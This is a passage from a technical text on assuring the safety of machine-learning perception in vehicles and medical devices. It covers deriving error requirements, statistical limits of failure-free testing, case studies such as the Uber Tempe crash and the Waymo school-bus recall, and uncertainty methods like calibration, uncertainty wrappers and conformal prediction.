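Those figures are useful for comparing designs but are of little use for predicting how a real aircraft would behave. The model moves the aircraft a whole band at a time and gives its steps no duration, so nobody can convert the result into failures per hour. It also draws a new error at each step from a fixed distribution. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts errors separately in bright and dark conditions and shows that the distribution depends on lighting. For an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight, the network was right on 964 bright images and gave the right position but the wrong heading on 74. In the dark it was right on 499 and made that mistake on 635. Darkness lasts for the whole journey,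 so the aircraft would face the worse distribution at every step.

The same assumption of independence affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested. A check on the network's internal values rejects 17.9 per cent of images, and the system takes another image after each rejection. The safeguard lowered the calculated failure probabilities. The aircraft aborts after ten rejections in a row, which has a probability of about 3 in 100 million if the rejections are independent. But if fog causes one rejection, the next image will probably be rejected too.

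### From a tolerable hazard rate to a required error rate

Engineers also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a requirement for the detector. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that safety cases often omit this step. One template they discuss contains two claims, that there will be at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but no argument connecting them.

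Pai makes such a connection for the system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs. A failed warning counts as minor because pilots also watch for the signs themselves, and the tolerable rate is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to cause a hazard, assigns missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Allowing for two signs per flight and a four-hour flight halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

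The physics then limits the number of images. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, three seconds of pilot reaction and the braking that follows take about 66 metres. That leaves a little over a second for the system's 12 images, of which at most six may be misses. If p is the miss rate per image and the misses are independent,

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

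where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different distribution and a threshold of five detections, and allowed 0.19.

A detector's permitted miss rate can be much lower when misses tend to follow one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver overlooks a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours and the manufacturer tolerates one resulting collision in 10 million hours. The detector may then fail in one in 1,000 of these encounters. If it fails only by missing all of ten given consecutive images, it could miss 50 per cent of images as long as the misses were independent. If each miss had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the limit would be 0.26 per cent. A requirement for the detector should therefore limit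 both the miss rate and the length of gaps in detection, and tests must establish both with enough statistical confidence.

Salay and colleagues build their requirements from patterns that pair a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one such pattern, a car waiting to turn across traffic repeatedly fails to detect an oncoming car. Engineers then set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur and how often a crash follows. The method keeps harmless misses of distant objects out of the calculation. Its weakness is that the estimated crash rate omits any dangerous pattern that nobody has listed.

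### Searching for the hazards

Three established methods help engineers find such patterns. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tabulates components, the ways each can fail, and the consequences. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to each function or flow in the system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control actions and examines how each could be dangerous if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, times it badly, or stops it too soon.

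| Method | A possible entry for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| FMEA | Detector misses a pedestrian in low sun; the car does not brake |
| HAZOP | "Late" object list; the car reacts to where the pedestrian was half a second ago |
| STPA | Software releases the brakes too soon because the tracker has deleted the pedestrian |

FMEA works well for a resistor, which can fail in only a few ways. A neural network has no comparable list of failure modes, and "wrong output" is too broad to be useful until engineers divide it by condition, object and duration. FMEA tables also usually treat one failure at a time.

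*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts guide words to learned components and tries them on an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera. The analysis covers the whole system, the development of the model, and the layers inside it. At the system level, the guide word "no" covers missing camera data, which can send the robot off course, and an acoustic guidance system is one remedy. At the development level, "less" means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Labelling mistakes are identified at this level as a cause of low accuracy. The method can find causes that an analysis of the finished robot would miss, but it still depends on what the experts can imagine. They also still have to link low accuracy to a particular collision, which is hard.

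STPA is better suited to failures in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous. It includes timing and human operators from the start. However, like the other two, it lists hazards without estimating their probabilities.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been travelling at 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, the same speed as in the braking example. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, reconstructs what the software did.

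| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
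| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, several times the car's stopping distance, and the system tracked her until the crash. It would have passed a test that counted only detections. However, the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

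The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It gave the operator no alert during that second. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to reduce the severity of an impact. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

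The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The companies expected the two radars to interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so this is a favourable estimate.

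The design relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Uber's test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). The other contributing factors the NTSB named were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was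 weak.

Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and has lifted the ban on maximum braking to soften an impact. It told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the collision. That is evidence that Uber repaired this fault, but its engineers already knew every detail of the case, so we can infer little from it about how the software would handle a different unexpected crossing.

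## How far testing can bound the failure rate

After engineers set a limit on how often a detector may fail, they need evidence that it stays below that limit. The direct method is to run the detector in realistic conditions and count the failures. A very reliable detector will usually have none, so engineers must work out how low a failure rate a run without failures can support.

### Three divided by n

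Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

An engineer who has seen no failures in n tests can reject any failure probability p that would have made this result unlikely. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 3.0, so p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the constant is 4.6. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists the resulting test lengths for each safety integrity level of IEC 61508.

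*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this long would be free of failures at most 5 per cent of the time. The calculation does not support Ladkin's description of this confidence level as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true.

| Requirement | Failure-free testing needed at 95% |
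|---|---|
| Stop-sign recogniser misses at most 0.2% of signs without warning | 1,500 signs |
| Taxiing system misses signs in at most 2 of 10,000 operations | 15,000 operations |
| 10⁻⁶ failures an hour | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ failures an hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ failures an hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

Testing is feasible for the top two rows. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. To bound the failure rate at 10⁻⁸ an hour, a test fleet of 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need ten years. A million customers' cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate the same hours in nine months, but by then the public would have been exposed to the risk the test was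 meant to rule out.

Even a component that meets the target can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it will fail 1.5 times on average in 300 million hours, and its chance of having no failures is only 22 per cent. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent. After one failure, the engineer needs about 470 million hours in total to support the same claim.

Counting images instead of hours does not shorten the test, because the permitted failure probability per image is smaller in proportion.

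### The case that it cannot be done

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into an argument about what anyone can know before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

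t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer with no strong prior belief about a program, who has seen it run for some time without failure, should give it an even chance of running as long again before it fails. For an even chance of a billion further hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, or begin with a strong belief that the program is that good. Littlewood and Strigini considered what could justify such a belief. A developer's record is weak evidence, because after n successful projects out of n, an observer without prior knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give only 90 per cent, and someone would have to know that all eight products met the extreme reliability target. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply only to a description of the system and its surroundings. Combining these kinds of evidence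 helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the reliability it can justify is still several orders of magnitude short of the target.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single failure would take 10 billion hours of testing to observe on average, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years.

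They also tested a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This difficulty is general, because testing reveals the frequent faults early and the remaining ones rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

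Neither argument shows that software cannot reach 10⁻⁹, since a program might be perfect without anyone being able to demonstrate it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They complained that others cited their argument to justify certifying software without any numbers.

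Both papers are about hand-written software. Reviewers cannot check a learned predictor against a specification in the same way, so its safety case has to rely more on testing.

### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are drawn from the conditions of future use. Ladkin gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination is absent from the supplier's operating records but occasionally occurs in a new customer's inputs, the software will fail at a rate that no one could have estimated from the records, even though the two sets of inputs differ in only this respect. For the pedestrian detector, a new type of headlight or a costume festival could have the same effect.

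The observer must also recognise every failure. Silent misses leave little trace in a log, so "no recorded failures" can mean that nobody checked. False alarms are hard to confirm because, if the car brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether it would have collided without braking. Someone has to reconstruct that in a simulation.

Independence is the assumption that video violates most plainly. In the previous section's Markov chain with a 5 per cent miss rate, a miss has a 90 per cent probability after another miss but only 0.5 per cent after a detection. The difference between these two probabilities, λ = 0.895, measures how strongly each image resembles the one before. For estimating the average miss rate, n such images are worth only

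n × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) ≈ n/18

independent ones. An hour of video then counts as 6,000 images instead of 108,000.

Even that can be far too optimistic. Suppose the hour shows 40 pedestrians, and that clothing and light decide whether the detector finds a given person, so the sample size is 40. If the detector missed nobody, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent of pedestrians. Treating every image as an independent test would give 0.003 per cent. The 40 encounters may also be related, for example if everyone was walking down the same sunny street. A test report should therefore state how many separate people, places and days the images cover.

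Some systems come close to meeting the assumption. Ladkin describes nuclear plant protection systems that start from the same state each time, respond to a brief sequence of readings and then reset, so one demand has little influence on the next. Emergency braking is similar if engineers treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one demand.

### A blood-pressure alarm tested on easy cases

The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, is a learned predictor in a bedside monitor. It forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the patient's arterial pressure wave, so that an anaesthetist can act early. *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension Based on High-fidelity Arterial Pressure Waveform Analysis* (Hatib and colleagues, 2018) reported that it detected 88 per cent of episodes 15 minutes ahead, with a specificity of 87 per cent.

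In the data used to test the Hypotension Prediction Index, a hypotensive episode meant a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The positive examples were recorded a fixed number of minutes before an episode, and the negative examples came from periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) points out that the negative examples therefore excluded the many patients who remain stable at about 70 mmHg. As a result, a reading of 70 mmHg in the test data was always followed by an episode. An alarm that sounded whenever the pressure fell below 75 mmHg would have had no false alarms on these data, but it would have had many in an operating theatre.

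Davies and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the manufacturer, replied with an analysis that ran forwards in time. They took the index at each moment and checked whether an episode followed, and reported performance similar to that of the original validation. This addresses the criticism that the index works only on selected data, but leaves open whether it adds anything to the pressure reading already on the screen. The same year, Mulder and colleagues compared the index with mean pressure in patients during surgery and found that a simple threshold on mean pressure predicted episodes equally well.

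Trials of treatment guided by the index have had mixed results. In the HYPE trial, Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced the time-weighted average depth of low blood pressure from 0.44 to 0.10 mmHg in a small group of patients. Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) found the same average, 0.14 mmHg, with and without the index in 214 patients, but clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. Neither trial compared the index with an early alarm based on pressure alone, which might have produced the same reduction as in HYPE by prompting anaesthetists to act sooner.

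Including more patients would not have corrected the original validation, because a larger sample chosen by the same rule has the same bias. The 3/n rule and similar bounds account only for chance variation in the sample.

### Starting from what is already known

One reply to the infeasibility argument is that engineers usually have evidence before testing begins, from laboratory tests, analyses and experience with similar products. Ordinary Bayesian statistics can include this evidence, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and after a test without failures the result depends heavily on those details.

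Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor state only a confidence θ that the failure rate meets a strict engineering goal. The method then searches all the prior beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the test shows no failures, the worst case puts probability θ on a rate exactly at the goal, and the rest on a rate just above the required limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. When the goal is far stricter than p, their formula implies that 95 per cent confidence takes about

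n = (1/p) × ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)

trials without failure. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ an hour:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 514 million |
| 50% | 294 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 94% | 19 million |

Prior confidence of 90 per cent cuts the test to a quarter of its length, but that is still 75 million hours, or 8,500 years. Most of the difficulty is then in justifying the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by established methods. Confidence of 90 per cent is more plausible for this subsystem than for a neural network, but the subsystem must be able to recognise the danger without relying on the network.

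The basic method also assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this assumption and found that good test results can eventually lower confidence. A system whose failures cluster can run perfectly for a very long time in easy conditions and then fail repeatedly. As a perfect run grows, it fits such a system better than a good one with a small, constant chance of failure. An assessor therefore needs considerable confidence in both the system and the independence of the trials before testing begins.

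### When the log leaves out the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines the effect of missing detail in operational records. Its example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind. An assessor might expect conservative Bayesian inference to cope with the missing detail, since it always assumes the worst case.

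As long as there are no failures, every version of the analysis, however detailed, requires the same number of correct decisions. After one failure, the required numbers differ. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more correct decisions would then restore 95 per cent confidence. In a case with about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before the failure, an assessor who knew the type of failure, and had evidence that even a good monitor occasionally makes both kinds of mistake, needed about 10¹³ more. The assessor who did not know the type appeared to need about a thousandth as many.

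If the assessor has no evidence that a good monitor produces both false positives and false negatives, no amount of further testing restores confidence after a failure. Suppose the failure was a false negative. The assessor cannot rule out that a monitor good enough to meet the target would practically never produce one. If that is so, a single false negative is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. The assessor would miss this if the log recorded only "failure", because a good monitor could have produced a false positive instead.

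The seemingly cautious analysis was therefore optimistic, because the method's guarantee holds only for the evidence given to it. Salako and Muhammad propose that an assessor with an incomplete log should repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keep the lowest result. Their data are synthetic and their targets illustrative, with no link to accidents per mile, so the factor of a thousand does not describe any real car. Even so, developers should record the type of each failure from the start, which takes little effort.

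### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Another reply applies Pai's sum over single inputs to whole regions of the input space. If region i makes up a share wᵢ of use and the component fails there with probability pᵢ, then

P(failure) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

If the component passes all nᵢ tests in each region i, and region i makes up a share wᵢ of driving, the 95 per cent upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 3 × max(wᵢ/nᵢ). If wet, unlit roads make up 1 per cent of driving, 10,000 independent encounters sampled in proportion to driving would include about 100 on such roads.

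| | 100 wet and unlit, 9,900 other | 5,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for wet, unlit roads alone | 3% | 0.06% |
| Bound for all driving | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| The same if such roads rise to 10% of driving | 0.3% | 0.054% |

Testing in proportion to use gives the best possible bound for all driving, which is 3/n. Dividing the input space doesn't improve that bound, but it protects against a wrong estimate of the weights. Splitting the tests evenly gives a slightly worse bound at first, but one that barely changes when the mix of roads does.

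Some models divide the input space into much smaller regions and assume that the network performs equally well throughout each one, so a single test covers the whole region. These models support stronger conclusions only because of this assumption, which engineers have to check separately. Engineers also still need to know how often cars encounter inputs from each region.

### Why bounds from the training data are loose

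Kaindl and Kramer proposed using generalisation bounds in safety cases. These bounds limit a model's true error by its error on the training data plus a penalty for the model's flexibility. In the simplest version, training chooses one of |H| possible models using m independent examples, and with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The formula includes the penalty because a flexible enough model can fit its examples by chance. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 256 to the power of a million possible versions. With a million training images and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 167 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Testing one finished network on a million fresh images removes the choice between models, and the same formula then gives a penalty of 0.12 percentage points.

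The bound is loose because it allows for every set of weights that training could have chosen, although training tends to produce only a small fraction of them. Newer bounds take this into account. For example, if engineers could compress the trained network to 10,000 bits without changing its answers, |H| would shrink to 2 to the power of 10,000 and the penalty to 6 percentage points. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged in 2020 that such bounds still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude. The bounds did rank models in roughly the right order, which makes them useful for choosing between networks.

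Tighter mathematics would not be enough to show that the component meets its safety target. Even an ideal bound from a million independent examples could hardly be lower than the bound from a failure-free test on a million, which is 3 in a million per image. The target allows only one in ten trillion. The bound also holds only if the images the car encounters follow the same distribution as the training set.

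### Testing faster, or only where it hurts

Accelerated testing works well for systems that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can reach the target that would otherwise take a million years. Testing can be sped up only a little when a camera delivers 30 images a second, although many computers can replay recordings in parallel.

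A team can also concentrate its testing on difficult conditions. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 happens in low sun. If the detector misses no pedestrian in 3,000 separate low-sun encounters, its miss probability in those conditions is below 0.1 per cent, so low sun contributes at most one miss per million encounters overall. The team would need about three million encounters in ordinary driving to include as many in low sun. The calculation depends on knowing the one-in-1,000 figure and on staging encounters that resemble real ones. It does not cover conditions that the team did not think of.

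Defect-based testing searches for inputs that make the detector fail, for example by altering images until the detector misses a pedestrian. It is often the quickest way to improve a detector. But because the search targets inputs that cause failures, the number of failures found does not measure how often drivers will encounter them. A search may also find no failures because it was poor rather than because the detector is good.

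Simulation can supply the missing hours. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the limit on test length, and that doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer is right. Suppose an assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the simulator renders wet roads at night so poorly that it hides a dangerous weakness. Another billion simulated miles would not change that figure, but a few thousand real encounters on wet roads could reduce it.

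### What an update does to earlier evidence

All these calculations apply to one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim be run on the version that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

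Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a fault introduced by a software release in August 2025. The release changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so the millions of miles driven before the release did not reveal the fault. Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

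On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's document states that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It does not attribute them to perception or any other part of the system, and one purpose of the query is to find the cause.

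Incidents could have become rarer per month after the repair, and rarer still per mile, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo has said it has received no citations since March. But citations undercount incidents, and the first known event in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation.

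The later incidents may also have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Even a fully successful repair of the August fault might not have prevented this.

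To show that a version illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with that version, all without a violation. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry some evidence across an update if the assessor can justify a degree of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, but Waymo's August 2025 release was worse than the previous version at handling school buses.

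## Attaching error bounds to individual predictions

A failure rate from testing is an average over many predictions, but the braking software acts on one prediction at a time. A pedestrian 15 metres away in daylight is easier to recognise than one 40 metres away in fog, so the first detection deserves more trust. Detectors already attach a score between 0 and 1 to each detection, but this score is usually not the probability that the detection is correct.

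### Scores and probabilities

For each box, a typical detector computes an unbounded number z and converts it to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training raises z for boxes that match a label and lowers it for the rest. Even when the network already gets a training image right, pushing the score closer to 1 reduces the penalty further. Scores on new images therefore tend to be too high.

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often its detections are correct. For example, boxes scored 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened in the networks it examined, even as classification errors became rarer.

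To measure calibration, engineers sort the boxes into bins by score and compute

calibration error = Σ w_b · |s_b − π_b|

where w_b is the share of all boxes that fall in bin b, s_b is their average score, and π_b is the share of them that are correct. Suppose 60 per cent of boxes have an average score of 0.95 but only 87 per cent of them are correct, while the rest average 0.60 and 58 per cent are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points.

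The usual corrections leave the network unchanged and adjust its scores, using labelled images kept out of training. Temperature scaling divides every z by one constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Platt scaling also adds a constant, and isotonic regression replaces the formula with a non-decreasing step function fitted to the data. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections on a camera detector and a lidar detector for road scenes, fitting a separate correction for each object class. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

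| Correction | Camera, normal data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, normal data | Lidar, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The corrections fitted on normal data still help on corrupted data, but much less. The last row shows Beemelmanns and colleagues' method, which adjusts an object's score based on how closely the network's internal values for it resemble those of correctly detected training objects. The gain is small, and the better version of the check took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, more than a quarter of the time between two camera images. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and did almost as well.

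Calibrated probabilities let a manufacturer set the detection threshold from a stated trade-off between false alarms and misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, start from the number of false alarms λ that a user would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping a bounding box that is real with probability p adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it is as bad as adding λp false alarms. The detector should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9 per cent for λ = 10. Their fitted probabilities were off by only 0.11 percentage points on the driving dataset BDD100K. In fog photographs from another collection, however, 17 per cent of the boxes given a probability near 9 per cent were real, so miscalibration can also make a detector drop boxes it should keep.

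Calibration describes only the boxes a detector outputs, so it doesn't account for pedestrians the detector misses. It is also averaged within each confidence bin, so scores can be well calibrated overall but unreliable at night, just as overall accuracy can be high despite misses.

### Ensembles and their cost

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. When they disagree about an image, the training data were probably not enough to determine the answer. This is the model uncertainty described earlier. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network by running it several times and switching off a random part of it each time.

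Both methods multiply the computation needed for each prediction. If one run takes 25 milliseconds, six runs in succession take 150, during which the car in the braking example travels three metres. An ensemble of six also needs memory for six sets of weights. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues state in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) that neither method comes with a statistical guarantee. The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if their shared training data contain no people in wheelchairs.

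Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the camera detector's calibration error rose from 8.6 points with a single uncorrected network to 9.1 with an ensemble of six networks and 9.5 with six dropout runs. The ensemble also lowered the accuracy score from 38 to 33 out of 100. They blame the step that merges boxes from different runs, which tended to combine neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one object. The result is therefore evidence against this merging method more than against ensembles in general.

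Engineers can instead train the network to output both a position and its spread in the same run, which takes less computation. They can check whether intervals meant to contain the true position 90 per cent of the time do so, and repeat the check for all other percentages. For the camera detector's positions, the average gap between the stated and actual percentages was 4.4 points, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.7. The ensemble's average gap was 28.9 points. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses such spreads to help an aircraft reject faulty estimates of its position relative to the runway.

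### Uncertainty wrappers

Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, estimate a network's uncertainty with a second model that people can read. The wrapper treats the network as a black box. It uses conditions such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens to compute an upper bound on the probability that the network's answer is wrong. A separate component checks whether the system is inside its operational domain, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany.

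The main part is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the rain heavy?" and "Is the image blurred?". Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which groups similar situations. Engineers grow the tree on training data, then sort fresh, representative data into the leaves and count the network's errors in each leaf to calculate its bound. If a leaf contains 200 independent cases and no errors, its error probability is below 3.4 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. An expert can inspect the whole tree, and running it takes a few comparisons.

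*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several images of the same traffic sign. The network misclassified 7.9 per cent of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.6 per cent on average, and to 3.7 per cent by the tenth image.

The error probability of the combined answer is hard to find. If the wrapper gives error probabilities of 5, 10 and 20 per cent for three images, multiplying them gives 0.1 per cent, but this assumes independent errors and was far too optimistic in the test. Taking the largest value was too cautious. The extended wrapper instead uses a second decision tree with more information about the series, including how many earlier answers agree with the current vote and how certain they were. For 66 per cent of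 cases, it bounded the error probability at 0.72 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. The single-image wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

Those figures depend on artificial rain, dirt and blur, although Groß and colleagues drew the combinations from historical weather records. The test also reused each series of sign images 28 times under different conditions. The 200 images in a leaf could therefore come from as few as 20 approaches to a sign, and a bound that treats them as independent would be too low. In service, the car must also measure the conditions correctly. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from camera images alone.

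The method also works outside driving. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies it to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that analyses cells as they pass through a laser beam.

### Split conformal prediction

Wrappers bound the probability that a given prediction is wrong. Conformal prediction instead fixes the permitted error probability in advance and widens the prediction until it meets that limit. The result is an interval for a distance estimate, or a set of possible classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", for a classification.

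*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most common version of conformal prediction. It works as follows when applied to a pedestrian's distance.

1. Train the network and fix its weights.
2. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, with the true distance y for each.
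3. Compute a score for each case that is larger when the prediction is worse, here the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
4. Choose the permitted error α. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
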